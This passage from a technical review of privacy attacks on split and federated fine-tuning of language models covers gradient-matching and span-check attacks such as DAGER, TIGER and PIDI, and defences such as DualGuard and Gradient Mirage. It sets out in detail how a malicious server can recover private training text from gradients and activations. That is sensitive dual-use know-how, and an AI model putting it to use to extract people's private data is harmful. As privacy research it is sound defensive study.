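DualGuard lowered the model's ROUGE-L on its own tasks by 1.0 to 3.9 points, averaging 2.4. Training took up to 13 per cent longer and used 5 to 18 per cent more memory. When Liu and colleagues left L_task out of the warm-up, so that the layers moved without regard for the task, performance fell much further, with GPT2-large's score on code dropping from about 80 to 29.

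The attacks in these tests all used the original pre-trained layers, so the tests don't show what a server that knew about DualGuard could do. A decoder score near zero shows only that a decoder built for the old Bottom no longer works. The smashed data may still contain the text, and the Trunk can evidently still use that data for the task. An informed server could run the same warm-up on auxiliary text and train a decoder on the result, much as Chen and colleagues imitated NoPeek. This might fail, because two warm-ups could move the layers in different directions. But because the Bottom is frozen, any text the server can match to its activations stays useful to the attack for the rest of training.

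Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey of split fine-tuning describes a more aggressive attack, in which a malicious server tampers with the gradients it returns so that the client's first layers learn to produce activations the server can easily invert. Freezing the Bottom should also block this attack, because the returned gradients then don't update those layers.

### Gradient Mirage: sending the gradient of a different loss

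DualGuard still sends a gradient that depends on every label, and LAMP scored 33 against it in one test. In the table above, adding noise to the gradient stopped TAG and LAMP and lowered task performance by an average of only 3.5 points. Miao and colleagues found a much worse trade-off on models with seven or eight billion parameters. On Llama-3-8B and CodeAlpaca, noise at ε = 128 limited BiSR's backward matching to a score of 2 but made training unstable. With weaker noise, at ε = 10,240, training was stable but the attack scored 56. Removing 70 per cent of the gradient's entries left the attack's score at 99.5.

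Their own defence, Gradient Mirage, exploits the fact that gradient matching depends on knowing the loss. The attacker assumes the ordinary next-token loss over the whole text. The client instead computes two losses from the same forward pass. It trains the Top on the full loss but discards that loss's gradient at the cut. The gradient it sends comes from a second loss, which it alters in three ways:

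- **Missing tokens.** The client sorts the tokens by how uncertain the model is about them and forms three groups, each with a mixture of easy and hard tokens. In each step, the second loss includes all of one group and a random part of the others.
- **Random scale.** The client multiplies each included token's loss by a random number between 1,500 and 2,000.
- **Random direction.** It replaces the gradient's direction with a random one drawn from a distribution centred on the true direction, and keeps the length. A parameter κ sets how tightly the distribution clusters, and a lower κ means more noise.

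Suppose the model expects "aspirin" after "the patient takes", and the client leaves the true label, "warfarin", out of the second loss. That position then adds no error to the gradient, as if the model had been right. An attacker who guessed "aspirin" would fit this gradient and have no reason to change the guess.

Training can still work because the Top learns from every token without added noise, and the distortion in the other layers' gradients partly averages out. If the client randomises each 4,096-number row separately with κ = 512, the average cosine similarity between the true and released directions is only about 0.12. But the errors point in random directions and tend to cancel over many tokens and steps, while the small component along the true direction adds up. Before updating the Bottom, the client divides its gradient by 1,750, the average of the random factors. The groups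 take turns, so every token contributes over the course of training.

The Trunk's own learning matters surprisingly little. On Llama-3-8B and CodeAlpaca, keeping the Trunk fixed raised perplexity only from 4.42 to 4.48. These are the results on CodeAlpaca for κ = 512, with BiSR's backward matching as the attack:

| Model | Attack score, no defence | Attack score, Mirage | Perplexity, no defence | Perplexity, Mirage | Perplexity, training only the Top |
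|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 20.2 | 4.44 | 4.45 | 4.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.0 | 9.5 | 4.73 | 4.82 | 4.96 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 99.8 | 7.0 | 4.38 | 5.30 | 5.44 |

The last column matters because a client that trains only the Top doesn't have to send a gradient. On Llama-3-8B, Gradient Mirage kept nearly all the benefit of training the whole model, but on DeepSeek it kept only about an eighth, so a cautious client might prefer to train the Top alone.

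Miao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the random scale and estimates one overall factor along with the labels. The attack scored 20.8 on Llama-3-8B, hardly better than the ordinary attack, but its estimates were probably poor. With a correct estimate, the average size of the factors wouldn't matter, yet the score fell from 36.0 when the average was 100 to 18.4 when it was 4,000. An attacker who had read the paper could divide the gradient by 1,750, which would leave a variation between tokens of about 14 per cent either way.

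That attacker might gain a lot, because with κ = 1,024 the ordinary attack scored 35 against the full defence and 71 when the client left out the random scaling. Matching by cosine similarity, which ignores overall scale, scored only 16 at the same κ, but it was also weaker than the ordinary attack when there was no defence, scoring 56. The tests don't include an attacker who estimates which tokens are missing, or one who combines the gradients that the same text produces in different epochs.

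Gradient Mirage does not alter the smashed data. BiSR's decoder works without the gradient, so the client needs a second defence for the smashed data. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) proposes MixGuard, a single defence for both the smashed data and the gradient. The client inserts secret tokens into the text, mixes hidden representations and perturbs the gradient.

If the client left the last few tokens of a text out of the loss, the gradient rows for those tokens would be exactly zero, and the server could see that something was missing. Gradient Mirage therefore always includes the last five tokens in the loss.

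### Decoys that the gradient gives away

*Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* describes a defence that failed because the returned gradient contained exact zeros. The system fine-tunes Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text and hides 32 real rows of activations among 48 decoy rows taken from other training text. It compresses each row to 64 numbers, then rotates and shuffles the rows differently for every request and adds noise. The system passed its original privacy check, which covered only these forward messages.

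The client computes its loss on the real rows alone, so the gradient for every decoy is exactly zero. The server can separate the real rows from the decoys by checking which gradients are zero. This worked on all 4,096 batches in each of nine training runs.

Sorting the rows revealed little of the text. To measure how much leaked, the study trained a probe to predict the token behind each row. Always guessing the most common token is right 5 to 6 per cent of the time, and the probe's accuracy was between 0.65 and 1.50 percentage points higher, or 0.92 on average. Most of this gain came from the forward messages, since a probe that used no gradient values gained 0.50 to 0.87 points once the rows were sorted. The gradient probe never recovered a rare token, and the study did not reconstruct any sentences.

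The system in those runs also exceeded its own limit on loss of model quality, which made it unsuitable for deployment. A second set of runs, with four layers on the server instead of eleven, met the limit. To pass the privacy check, the upper confidence bound on the probe's gain could be at most 1.0 point. All six runs passed when the probe used only the forward messages, with bounds between 0.39 and 0.77, but all six failed when the gradient was included, with bounds between 1.44 and 2.18.

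The fix was to limit the length of each gradient row and add noise to it, so that decoys no longer had zero gradients. The probes then did no better than the constant guess. The fix raised loss on held-out text by about 0.01 nats, which is roughly a 1 per cent increase in perplexity.

These probes had an advantage that DualGuard's attackers lacked, because they trained on labelled output from the defended system itself. They were still simple attacks on single tokens. The study lists five kinds of attack that it didn't measure:

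- combining observations from many training steps
- using what the server's own part of the model retains from training
- exploiting timing and other metadata
- inferring whether a text was in the training data, or general properties of that data
- recovering text from the response side

The first of these seems the most serious omission, because the defence makes fresh random changes each time, so each repetition of a text gives the server another noisy view of it. The system was also far from a normal split model, since the server trained a stand-in with only about 100 parameters in place of the real layers. The lesson about zeros applies to any system that excludes decoys from its loss, but the size of the leak may differ.

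### PIDI: prompts and answers without gradients

*From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) tested DualGuard again on larger models, after fine-tuning had finished. Its attack, PIDI, runs at inference, when the client uses its fine-tuned model to answer prompts. The model is split in the same way, but there is no backward pass. The experiments try to recover only these prompts and answers, not the training text. Fine-tuning is used only to prepare the models and build in the defences.

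The server first uses the pre-trained Top to guess the answer and a BiSR-type decoder to guess the prompt. It then refines both guesses by fitting their embeddings to the smashed data, as in BiSR's forward matching. The smashed data covers both the prompt and the answer because the client feeds each new token back through the Bottom.

Long texts make this search difficult, so PIDI handles 50 tokens at a time. In a decoder model, the activations at the first 50 positions don't depend on later tokens. The server can therefore fit the first 50 tokens, hold them fixed while it fits the next 50, and finish by adjusting the whole text together.

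Gu and colleagues used three models with three to eight billion parameters and three question-and-answer datasets covering general, medical and financial topics. The client held four blocks at each end of the model. They measured recovery with BLEU, which counts matching runs of up to four words and is scaled here from 0 to 100. PIDI scored 84 to 100 on prompts and 66 to 98 on answers, while BiSR without its gradient stage scored 60 to 94 and 4 to 76. In a separate test on the smallest model, increasing the client's share from three blocks at each end to six lowered PIDI's combined score from 95 to 73.

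The decoder trained on 50 examples from the client's own training set, which a server would not normally have. This favoured the attacker, although the final scores depended little on the number of examples once there were a few.

Against DualGuard, PIDI's recovery scores were 30 or less for prompts but 59 to 99 for answers. In three of the nine model-dataset combinations, it recovered answers better from the defended model than from the undefended one. The pre-trained Top alone scored 32 to 84 on answers, whereas in the original DualGuard tests it never scored above 6 on training text. The measures, models and penalty weights all differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Gu and colleagues think the Trunk pulls the Top back during fine-tuning despite the penalty. If so, the training labels would also be at risk on these larger models.

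The paper's own defence, ADMI, warms up the client's layers with the real Trunk instead of a small substitute. During full fine-tuning, it also passes the smashed data through a layer that adds learned noise and limits how much information about the text gets through. Against ADMI, PIDI's combined score was below 8 in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on general questions, where PIDI scored 49 on answers and the pre-trained Top alone scored 76. ADMI increased total training time by 57 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and 27 per cent on Llama-3-8B.

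The attacks on ADMI, like those on DualGuard, used the pre-trained client layers and did not adapt to the defence. The warm-up may also expose the training text, because the client sends smashed data to the server before the noise layer is in place. The client's Bottom starts out in its pre-trained state, and BiSR's decoder is built to recover text from the output of a Bottom in that state. DualGuard avoids this by running its warm-up on the client's machine. An evaluation limited to prompts and answers after training can't detect such a leak.

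### Recovering training text from hidden states alone

Attacks on activations also work during fine-tuning, and protecting the gradient cannot stop them. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) describes an attack on a model whose layers are spread over many machines, one of which belongs to the attacker. Like BiSR's server, the attacker trains a decoder on activations from public text. The attack recovered private emails with 62 per cent accuracy while the participants fine-tuned GPT2-XL.

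*LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) describes an attack that does not require the gradient. The attacker proposes candidate tokens from the activations, and can add more from the gradient if it is available. It then builds the text from left to right. At each step, it appends each candidate to its two best partial guesses, runs the results through the client's layers, and keeps the two whose activations are closest to the ones it observed. Hiding the gradient removes some candidates, but the attacker can still check every guess against the activations.

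## DAGER: exact recovery by testing every token

A weight gradient sums the contributions of every token in a batch, but the server can still check whether a particular token was among them. DAGER (Discreteness-Based Attack on Gradients for Exact Recovery), which Petrov and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, uses this check to test real tokens directly, whereas gradient matching adjusts a guess. Testing tokens this way is possible because they come from a finite vocabulary that the server already has. On decoder models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, DAGER often recovered every text in a batch word for word.

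The attacker needs the model's current weights and the gradients of the first two attention layers, but not the labels, the text lengths, the gradient of the embedding matrix or a second language model to judge which wording is plausible. The choice of loss matters little as long as the loss depends on every token. Petrov and colleagues mostly attacked models being trained as sentence classifiers. On batches of 16 sentences, scores also stayed above 99 with next-token training and with an artificial loss that measured only the size of the model's output.

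### The space a gradient spans

Suppose a batch contains b tokens in total, not counting padding. Let Z be the input to an attention layer, with one row of d numbers for each token. The layer multiplies Z by its query matrix W to get the queries Q. As in any linear layer, the gradient for W is

∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q.

Each of this gradient's d columns is a weighted sum of the same b token vectors. The columns therefore span at most b dimensions, so the gradient's rank is at most b. *SPEAR* (2024), an earlier attack on fully connected networks, uses this rank to determine the batch size.

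Petrov and colleagues prove two theorems about this space, both for the case where b is smaller than d:

1. If ∂L/∂Q has rank b, the columns of ∂L/∂W span exactly the same space as the rows of Z. The formula already puts every column inside the space of token vectors, and the rank condition ensures that the multiplication loses none of its dimensions. Every true token vector therefore lies in the space that the attacker can see.
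2. A random vector of d numbers has zero probability of lying in that space. The reason is the same as for a plane in an ordinary room, which has no volume, so a random point almost never falls exactly on it.

The rank condition means that no token's error signal is a combination of the other tokens' signals. This usually holds, but there are exceptions at both ends of a text. In next-token training, the last token serves only as a label, so its vector doesn't contribute to the gradient and the attack misses it.

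In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is 1 regardless of its query, so its row of ∂L/∂Q is zero and the token is missing from the query gradient. The key and value gradients contain it, and the theorem applies to them too. GPT-2 stores the query, key and value matrices as one matrix, which may be why the attack could recover the first tokens of its texts. LLaMA models put a fixed start marker in front of the text, so the missing token is the marker.

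The theorem places no condition on Z, so it still applies when words repeat. If two texts start with the same word, that word contributes the same vector for both texts at the first layer, and the space is one dimension smaller.

### Testing a candidate

In the earlier three-dimensional example, two tokens with embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) produced a gradient with columns (0.5, 1, 2) and (−1, 1, −1). The vector (−2, −1, 1) is perpendicular to the plane these columns span. A candidate embedding's distance from the plane is the absolute value of its dot product with this vector, divided by the vector's length, √6.

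| Candidate | Dot product with normal | Distance from plane | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | Passes, correctly |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | Passes, correctly |
| (1, 1, 0) | −3 | 1.22 | Fails, correctly |
| (1, 1, 3) | 0 | 0 | Passes, wrongly |

The last candidate is the sum of the two true embeddings. It wasn't in the batch, but it lies in the plane, so we can't rule it out using this gradient alone.

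In a real model, the space has many dimensions, so the attacker describes it with a set of perpendicular directions instead of a single normal. It finds them by singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that splits a matrix into independent directions and measures the strength of each. For a candidate vector z, the span check computes

distance = ‖z − projection of z onto the space‖.

Computers round numbers, so even a true token's distance isn't exactly zero. DAGER accepts distances below 10⁻⁵ in the first layer and 10⁻³ in the second. These tight thresholds make it sensitive to noise. In *TIGER*, several of the same researchers later found that adding noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to the gradient cut DAGER's score on Gemma-3-4B from 93.7 to 0.

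### Why few wrong tokens pass, and what removes them

In the example, only one direction is perpendicular to the plane, so a wrong candidate passes if its component in that direction happens to be zero. A larger model leaves many more such directions. Petrov and colleagues tested GPT-2, where d is 768, on a batch of 32 texts with 391 tokens, which leaves 377. To pass, a wrong candidate would need components of almost exactly zero in all of them. A random vector of length 1 would typically lie about 0.7 from the space, which is about 70,000 times the first-layer threshold.

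But a model's embeddings aren't random. In the same test, just under 300 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens passed the first-layer check as possible first words, although the batch had only 32 texts. The check eliminated more than 99% of the vocabulary, but most of the remaining candidates were wrong.

One likely cause is that GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding. Suppose "the" occurs at positions 1 and 2 in different texts, and "patient" occurs at position 2. Leaving aside normalisation, the vector for "the" at position 1, minus the vector for "the" at position 2, plus the vector for "patient" at position 2, equals the vector for "patient" at position 1. That vector therefore lies in the space, so "patient" passes as a first word even if no text starts with it. The first layer can therefore reveal which tokens are in the batch without fully determining their positions.

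A second check, at the second attention layer, removes these accidental matches. Before that layer, the first transformer block mixes each token's vector with those of earlier tokens and applies nonlinear functions. A candidate that was the sum of two true vectors before the block is therefore very unlikely to be a combination of true vectors after it. The true tokens pass again because the theorem holds at every layer. In the 391-token batch, only the 32 correct starting tokens remained after the second check.

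### Growing a decoder's text

Because a decoder's vectors don't depend on later tokens, the attacker can check the start of a text without knowing how it continues. The attack runs as follows:

1. Compute the first-layer vector for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and keep the tokens that pass the first-layer check. This gives a set of candidates for each position. The last position with any candidates gives the length of the longest text.
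2. Run each candidate first token through the first block, and keep those that pass the second-layer check.
3. Extend every surviving prefix with each candidate for the next position, run the results through the first block, and check the vector at the new position.
4. Repeat until no extension passes, then return the best distinct texts, up to the batch size.

Suppose a client trains on "the patient takes warfarin daily" and "this drug thins blood quickly", with one token per word, and the first-layer check finds only the two correct candidates at each position. The candidates for the first two positions form four possible prefixes: "the patient", "the drug", "this patient" and "this drug". The second-layer check keeps "the patient" and "this drug", and the search continues from those two.

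Dropping wrong prefixes early greatly reduces the number of checks. With 32 texts of twelve tokens, and 32 candidates for each position, there are 32¹², or about 10¹⁸, possible texts. If the attacker keeps 32 correct prefixes at each step, it tests only 1,024 extensions per position, or 11,296 checks in all. Petrov and colleagues found that in practice each candidate set had one to ten times as many tokens as there were texts, so the real number is somewhat higher.

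LLaMA models add positional information inside the attention layer, after multiplying by the query matrix. The first-layer gradient therefore gives one set of tokens for the whole batch, without their positions, and the attacker has to try the whole set at every step. According to the analysis in *DAGER*, doubling the text length multiplies the computation needed for the sequence search by about 8 for GPT-2 and 16 for LLaMA. Both searches are manageable because the attack never computes a gradient of its own and runs candidates through only one block of the model.

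On GPT-2, an average batch took at most about eight minutes. On LLaMA-2 7B, the time rose from under five minutes for a single sentence to more than five hours for a batch of 128 film-review sentences. That is slow for testing a method but would be unlikely to deter an attacker who wanted a particular client's records.

### Why encoders need a larger search

In an encoder such as BERT, the second-layer vector for "the" also depends on "patient", "takes" and every token after them. The attacker therefore can't test a prefix and has to run the second-layer check on complete texts. With B candidates for each position, every extra token multiplies the number of possible texts by B, so the computation grows exponentially with text length. For a decoder, it grows polynomially.

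Petrov and colleagues used several shortcuts to keep this search manageable. BERT ends each text with a special token, so the attack can infer the text lengths from the positions where that token passes the first-layer check. It starts with the shortest texts and, after recovering them, removes their tokens from the candidate sets. It also keeps only the B best candidates at each position. If more than ten million combinations remain for a given length, it tests a random sample of ten million.

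The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on BERT base. SST-2 consists of film-review phrases, typically 4 to 13 words long, a little longer than CoLA's sentences. Rotten Tomatoes, another film-review dataset, has sentences of 10 to 27 words.

| Dataset | Batch of 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 67.8 |
| SST-2 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 74.1 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 100.0 | 98.1 | 66.8 | 37.1 |

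The sampling limit explains much of this pattern. Four texts with ten unknown tokens each have about a million possible combinations, and the attacker can test them all. Eight such texts have about a billion, so a sample of ten million covers 1 per cent. At twenty unknown tokens each, even four texts have about a trillion. A single text has only one candidate for each position, so the attacker doesn't need to search.

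DAGER still recovered more than LAMP in every one of these tests and was much better at word order. For eight CoLA sentences, its ROUGE-2 was 48.8, compared with LAMP's 13.1. But DAGER lost its speed advantage on longer sentences, taking 195 hours to attack 100 batches of eight Rotten Tomatoes sentences, compared with LAMP's 83.

Some newer encoders are even harder to attack because, like LLaMA, they apply positional information inside the attention layer. The first-layer check therefore reveals which tokens are in the batch but not their order. For just two texts of 16 tokens each, *TIGER* puts the number of possible arrangements at about 1.3 × 10³⁵.

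### Why a larger model leaks more

On decoders, the main obstacle is the requirement that b be smaller than d. These are the ROUGE-1 scores for large batches on GPT-2 base, where d is 768, and LLaMA-2 7B, where d is 4,096:

| | GPT-2, 64 texts | GPT-2, 128 texts | LLaMA-2, 64 texts | LLaMA-2, 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions per text | 12 | 6 | 64 | 32 |
| CoLA | 100.0 | 30.3 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
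| SST-2 | 92.9 | 13.7 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 2.8 | 0.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

The first row gives d divided by the number of texts, roughly the average text length at which the tokens fill the space. On GPT-2, batches of 64 CoLA sentences are short enough to stay under this limit, but batches of 64 Rotten Tomatoes sentences exceed it. On LLaMA-2, every batch in the table is under the limit, and the attack recovered nearly all the text.

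The larger model leaks more because its larger hidden dimension gives the gradient more independent directions in which to hold separate tokens. The number of parameters matters only indirectly, and a model with twice as many layers but the same hidden dimension would have the same limit, since DAGER uses only the first two attention layers. On 64 Rotten Tomatoes sentences, DAGER scored 44.1 with GPT-2 large, which has a hidden dimension of 1,280, and 2.8 with GPT-2 base. Gradient matching shows no such clear pattern.

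A larger vocabulary makes little difference, because it only adds more candidates to test. LLaMA-3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, four times that of LLaMA-2, but DAGER still scored above 99 on batches of 32 texts. It also scored above 99 on single texts with a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 base for two epochs also had little effect, lowering the score on 32 Rotten Tomatoes sentences from 98.0 to 96.4. Gradients that shrink during fine-tuning still span the space of the token vectors, although very small gradients are harder to separate from rounding errors.

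When the token vectors span the whole space, every candidate passes the check. DAGER therefore keeps at most d − 20 directions, dropping the weakest. The true vectors no longer lie exactly in the reduced space, but some still come close enough to pass. On GPT-2, dropping directions raised the score from 75.0 to 92.9 for 64 SST-2 phrases and from 0 to 30.3 for 128 CoLA sentences. On Rotten Tomatoes, the score fell from 98.0 at 32 sentences to 2.8 at 64, although Petrov and colleagues say that the attack weakens only gradually as b grows.

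### Long texts

The limit depends on the total number of tokens, so a few long documents use up the space as quickly as many short sentences. With texts of 512 tokens:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Texts that fit | Texts that fill the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 768 | 1 | 2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 4,096 | 7 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 8,192 | 15 | 16 |

Eight texts of 512 tokens contain 4,096 tokens in total, which equals LLaMA-2's hidden dimension, so the theorems no longer apply. Petrov and colleagues describe b < d as "almost always satisfied" for practical models. That is reasonable for the short sentences in most of their tests, but a client that fine-tunes on reports or contracts could easily exceed the limit in a single batch. The limit is much lower for LoRA adapters, because the adapter's rank replaces d. *MineGrad* (2026) reports that DAGER does much worse when that rank is below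 the text length of 16 tokens.

Below the limit, length alone doesn't stop the attack. On GPT-2 base, with one text per batch, DAGER perfectly recovered the 512-token extracts from court judgments on which LAMP had largely failed.

DAGER seems to recover several long texts together less well than the rank limit predicts. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, ran their own implementation of DAGER on film reviews of up to 512 tokens, using GPT-J-6B, whose hidden dimension is also 4,096. ROUGE-1 was 99.2 for one review, 93.2 for two, 88.5 for four and 69.3 for eight. Recovery had already fallen at two reviews, which together have at most 1,024 tokens, a quarter of the limit.

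In their examples, DAGER merges reviews with similar openings and repeats words that fit the nearby text. Both errors are natural for a search that extends prefixes, because a wrong token accepted early stays in every sequence built on it. This is more likely in longer texts.

However, Li and Li report almost the same scores on GPT-2, including 68.2 for eight reviews. This is hard to reconcile with the rank limit, because eight reviews of just 100 tokens each would exceed GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Petrov and colleagues' scores dropped sharply when their batches exceeded the limit. The new implementation may differ from the original in a way that affects the results, which makes them weak evidence about exactly where recovery starts to fail.

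### Several training steps before each report

DAGER also works on FedAvg, by treating the client's total weight change much like a single gradient. Z now contains the token vectors of every text the client used in the round. The gradient from each step is still Zᵀ times an error matrix, with zeros in the rows of texts that weren't used in that step. Adding up the steps gives Zᵀ times the sum of the error matrices, the same form as before.

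This is exact in the first layer if the client freezes its embeddings, because the vectors entering that layer then stay the same throughout. It is approximate in the second layer, because the vectors entering that layer have passed through the first block, whose weights change slightly at every step.

The tests used GPT-2 base and 16 Rotten Tomatoes sentences. In the standard set-up, the client went through the sentences ten times in groups of four, making 40 steps, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. DAGER's ROUGE-1 was 95.4. Varying one setting at a time gave these results:

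| Setting | Scores |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | *DAGER*: 100.0 at 10⁻⁵, 95.4 at 10⁻⁴, 84.2 at 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Passes through the data | 98.4 for 2, 95.4 for 10, 96.0 for 20 |
| Sentences per step | 93.2 for 2, 95.4 for 4, 100.0 for 16 |

The learning rate had the largest effect, as expected if the approximation in the second layer is the weak point. Using fewer sentences per step also lowered the score, probably because the client takes more steps and its weights move further. Petrov and colleagues argue that learning rates of 10⁻³ or more are usually too high for training to converge, so a client couldn't protect itself just by raising the rate.

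These results probably overstate the danger to a typical FedAvg client, because the rank limit applies to all the different texts used in the round, however small the individual steps are. Sixteen sentences fit easily within the limit, but a client that trains on several hundred documents before sending its update would far exceed it.

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Many people fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately. The total change then generally wouldn't span the same space as the token vectors, so the span check wouldn't work on it directly.

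## TIGER: recovery from noisy and rounded gradients

DAGER accepts a token only if its vector lies almost exactly in the space that the gradient spans. A little noise or rounding shifts that space, and then even the true tokens fail the test. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues introduced TIGER (Transformer Data Inversion from Gradients via Embedding-subspace Reconstruction) in June 2026. It uses the same space but replaces the pass-or-fail threshold with a search, adjusting a guessed embedding until it lies as close to the space as possible. On a decoder, TIGER recovered most of a single short text at noise levels that cut DAGER's score to zero. Noise protected batches of several texts much more effectively.

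### Turning the span check into a loss

Adding random noise to every entry of a gradient gives it full rank, so its span can no longer be used to identify the true tokens. But the attacker can discard all but the strongest directions, keeping one for each token in the batch, and these still roughly match the span of the gradient before noise was added.

Suppose that noise leaves a true token's unit vector 0.001 from the kept directions. DAGER rejects the token because this distance is 100 times its first-layer threshold. But the token is still far closer than a typical wrong one. In Gemma-3-4B, which has a hidden dimension of 2,560, a random unit vector would typically lie about 0.997 from the space of a 16-token text.

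TIGER makes use of this difference by minimising the distance. For one token, the loss is

ℓ = Σ_l ‖ẑ_l − P_l ẑ_l‖².

Here ẑ_l is the token's hidden state at the input to attention layer l, scaled to length 1, and P_l ẑ_l is its projection onto the directions kept for that layer. Each term of the loss is the squared sine of the angle between the hidden state and the space those directions span. Without the scaling, the search could lower the loss just by shrinking the vectors towards zero.

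In the earlier three-dimensional example, the guess (1, 1, 0) has a loss of 0.75. The loss falls to 0.17 halfway to the true embedding, (1, 0, 2), and to zero when the guess reaches it. DAGER would reject the first two vectors, but the search can follow the falling loss toward the true embedding.

Like DAGER, TIGER needs more than one layer to rule out mixtures of true embeddings, so it sums the loss over the first 15 attention layers. Each layer's gradient carries its own noise, so summing also reduces the effect of errors in any one layer. In tests, recovery improved quickly as the first few layers were added and levelled off between 10 and 15 layers.

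### Decoders: one token at a time

In a decoder, the attacker can recover each text from left to right, as DAGER does. For each position, TIGER works as follows:

1. Draw 500 starting vectors from a distribution fitted to the embeddings found at that position in public text.
2. Place each one after the vectors already recovered for this text, and run the sequence through the early blocks.
3. Take 3,000 small steps that lower the loss at the new position.
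4. Keep the vector with the lowest loss from all 500 runs.

After processing the last text, the attack replaces each vector with the vocabulary embedding closest to it in direction. Because this happens only at the end, small errors in early vectors can affect later positions. An attacker might do better by choosing a real token at each step.

The first token needs extra care. The first tokens of all the texts fit equally well, so the search could find the same one every time and return the same text repeatedly. From the second text onwards, TIGER adds a penalty to the first token's loss:

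λ Σ_l ‖R_l ẑ_l‖²,

where R_l projects onto the part of the space that the first tokens already found occupy. The weight λ is 0.1 for a batch of two and 0.0125 for a batch of eight. In a test with batches of four and mild noise, leaving out the penalty lowered ROUGE-1 from 54.9 to 32.0. The penalty probably hurts recovery when two texts really do start with the same word.

### Encoders: all tokens together

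In an encoder, every hidden state depends on the whole text, so TIGER adjusts all the embeddings in the batch at once. It sums the same loss over every position, but the sum can be low even when several guesses are identical. If both guesses in the three-dimensional example were (1, 0, 2), both would lie in the plane and the loss would be zero, but the attack would have missed the second token.

A second loss penalises this by reversing the comparison:

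ℓ_back = Σ_l Σ_i ‖u_i − P̄_l u_i‖².

The vectors u_i are the perpendicular directions kept for layer l, and P̄_l projects onto the space that the guessed hidden states span. Two copies of (1, 0, 2) span only a line, so they leave one direction of the plane uncovered and the second loss is 1. This loss falls to zero when the guesses span the plane. TIGER minimises the first loss plus 0.3 times the second.

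Kalikman and colleagues tested the encoder attack without the second loss on ten batches of four 32-token texts. ROUGE-1 fell from 72.2 to 41.4. None of the ten attacks recovered four different texts, and in three of them all four reconstructions matched the same text.

### What the attacker has to know

To use TIGER, an attacker needs the model's current weights and the gradients of its attention layers, but not the labels or the gradient of the embedding matrix. The attacker must also know the batch size and the length of every text, which *DAGER* does not require.

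These lengths matter most when the gradient is noisy. In a clean gradient, the attacker can infer the number of contributing tokens from the rank. Noise obscures the rank, so TIGER uses the known token count to decide how many directions to keep. An attacker without the lengths could guess them, but the number of combinations grows quickly with batch size, and each guess requires repeating a compute-intensive search.

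The choice of public text for the starting vectors matters less. In the main tests, it came from WikiText, the same collection as the private passages. Using film reviews instead raised the decoder's ROUGE-1 from 54.9 to 55.4. Starting vectors that ignored position scored 46.0, and vectors whose numbers were each chosen independently scored 24.3.

### Noise on a decoder's gradients

The decoder tests attacked Gemma-3-4B-IT during next-token training. Each setting used ten batches of 16-token WikiText passages, so a score for single texts rests on only about 150 tokens. The noise level is the standard deviation of the random number added to each gradient entry. These are TIGER's ROUGE-1 scores:

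| Noise level | 1 text | 2 texts | 4 texts | 8 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 83.9 |
| 0.00005 | 95.9 | 63.6 | 54.9 | 39.7 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 49.6 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored between 85.8 and 93.7 without noise and zero at every noise level in the table.

The sharp drop in score from one text to two at a noise level of 0.0001 may come from errors in the first tokens. If TIGER gets a first token wrong, it often fails on the rest of that text, and recovering one text but losing the other would give a score near 50. Batching also weakens the signal, because averaging reduces each text's contribution while the noise stays the same. Noise in a table the size of Gemma-3-4B's query gradient has directions up to about 100 times as strong as the noise level. At a noise level of 0.001, it can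 therefore hide any token direction with a strength below about 0.1.

The lowest scores may reflect little more than shared common words. TIGER scored 19.4 at the strongest noise, about the same as the 18.5 that LAMP, the gradient-matching attack, scored on batches of eight in the encoder tests. Those tests used passages of the same kind, and LAMP largely failed on them.

The length of the texts affected TIGER's recovery much less than the number of texts. At a noise level of 0.00005, TIGER scored 91.2 on a single text of 128 tokens but only 39.7 on eight texts of 16 tokens each, the same total number of tokens.

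### How much of the advantage is new

DAGER's zeros come from a version with fixed thresholds. *DAGER* also describes a version adapted to noise, which averages the distance over several layers and keeps 100 directions. Li and Li tested SOMP, another attack based on gradient subspaces, at the same noise levels. Both experiments used GPT-2 and single film-review sentences:

| Noise level | Adapted DAGER, GPT-2 | SOMP, GPT-2 | TIGER, Gemma-3-4B |
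|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 97.4 |
| 0.00005 | 46.9 | 55.9 | 95.9 |
| 0.0001 | 20.7 | 26.7 | 94.1 |
| 0.0005 | 5.6 | 9.6 | Not tested |

TIGER's scores are much higher, but they come from different test conditions. The same noise distorts a small gradient more than a large one. DAGER's experiments trained GPT-2 to classify sentences using a new output layer with very small initial weights, which made the gradients reaching the attention layers small. Running all three attacks on the same noisy gradients would show how much of the gap comes from TIGER's method.

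### Rounded gradients

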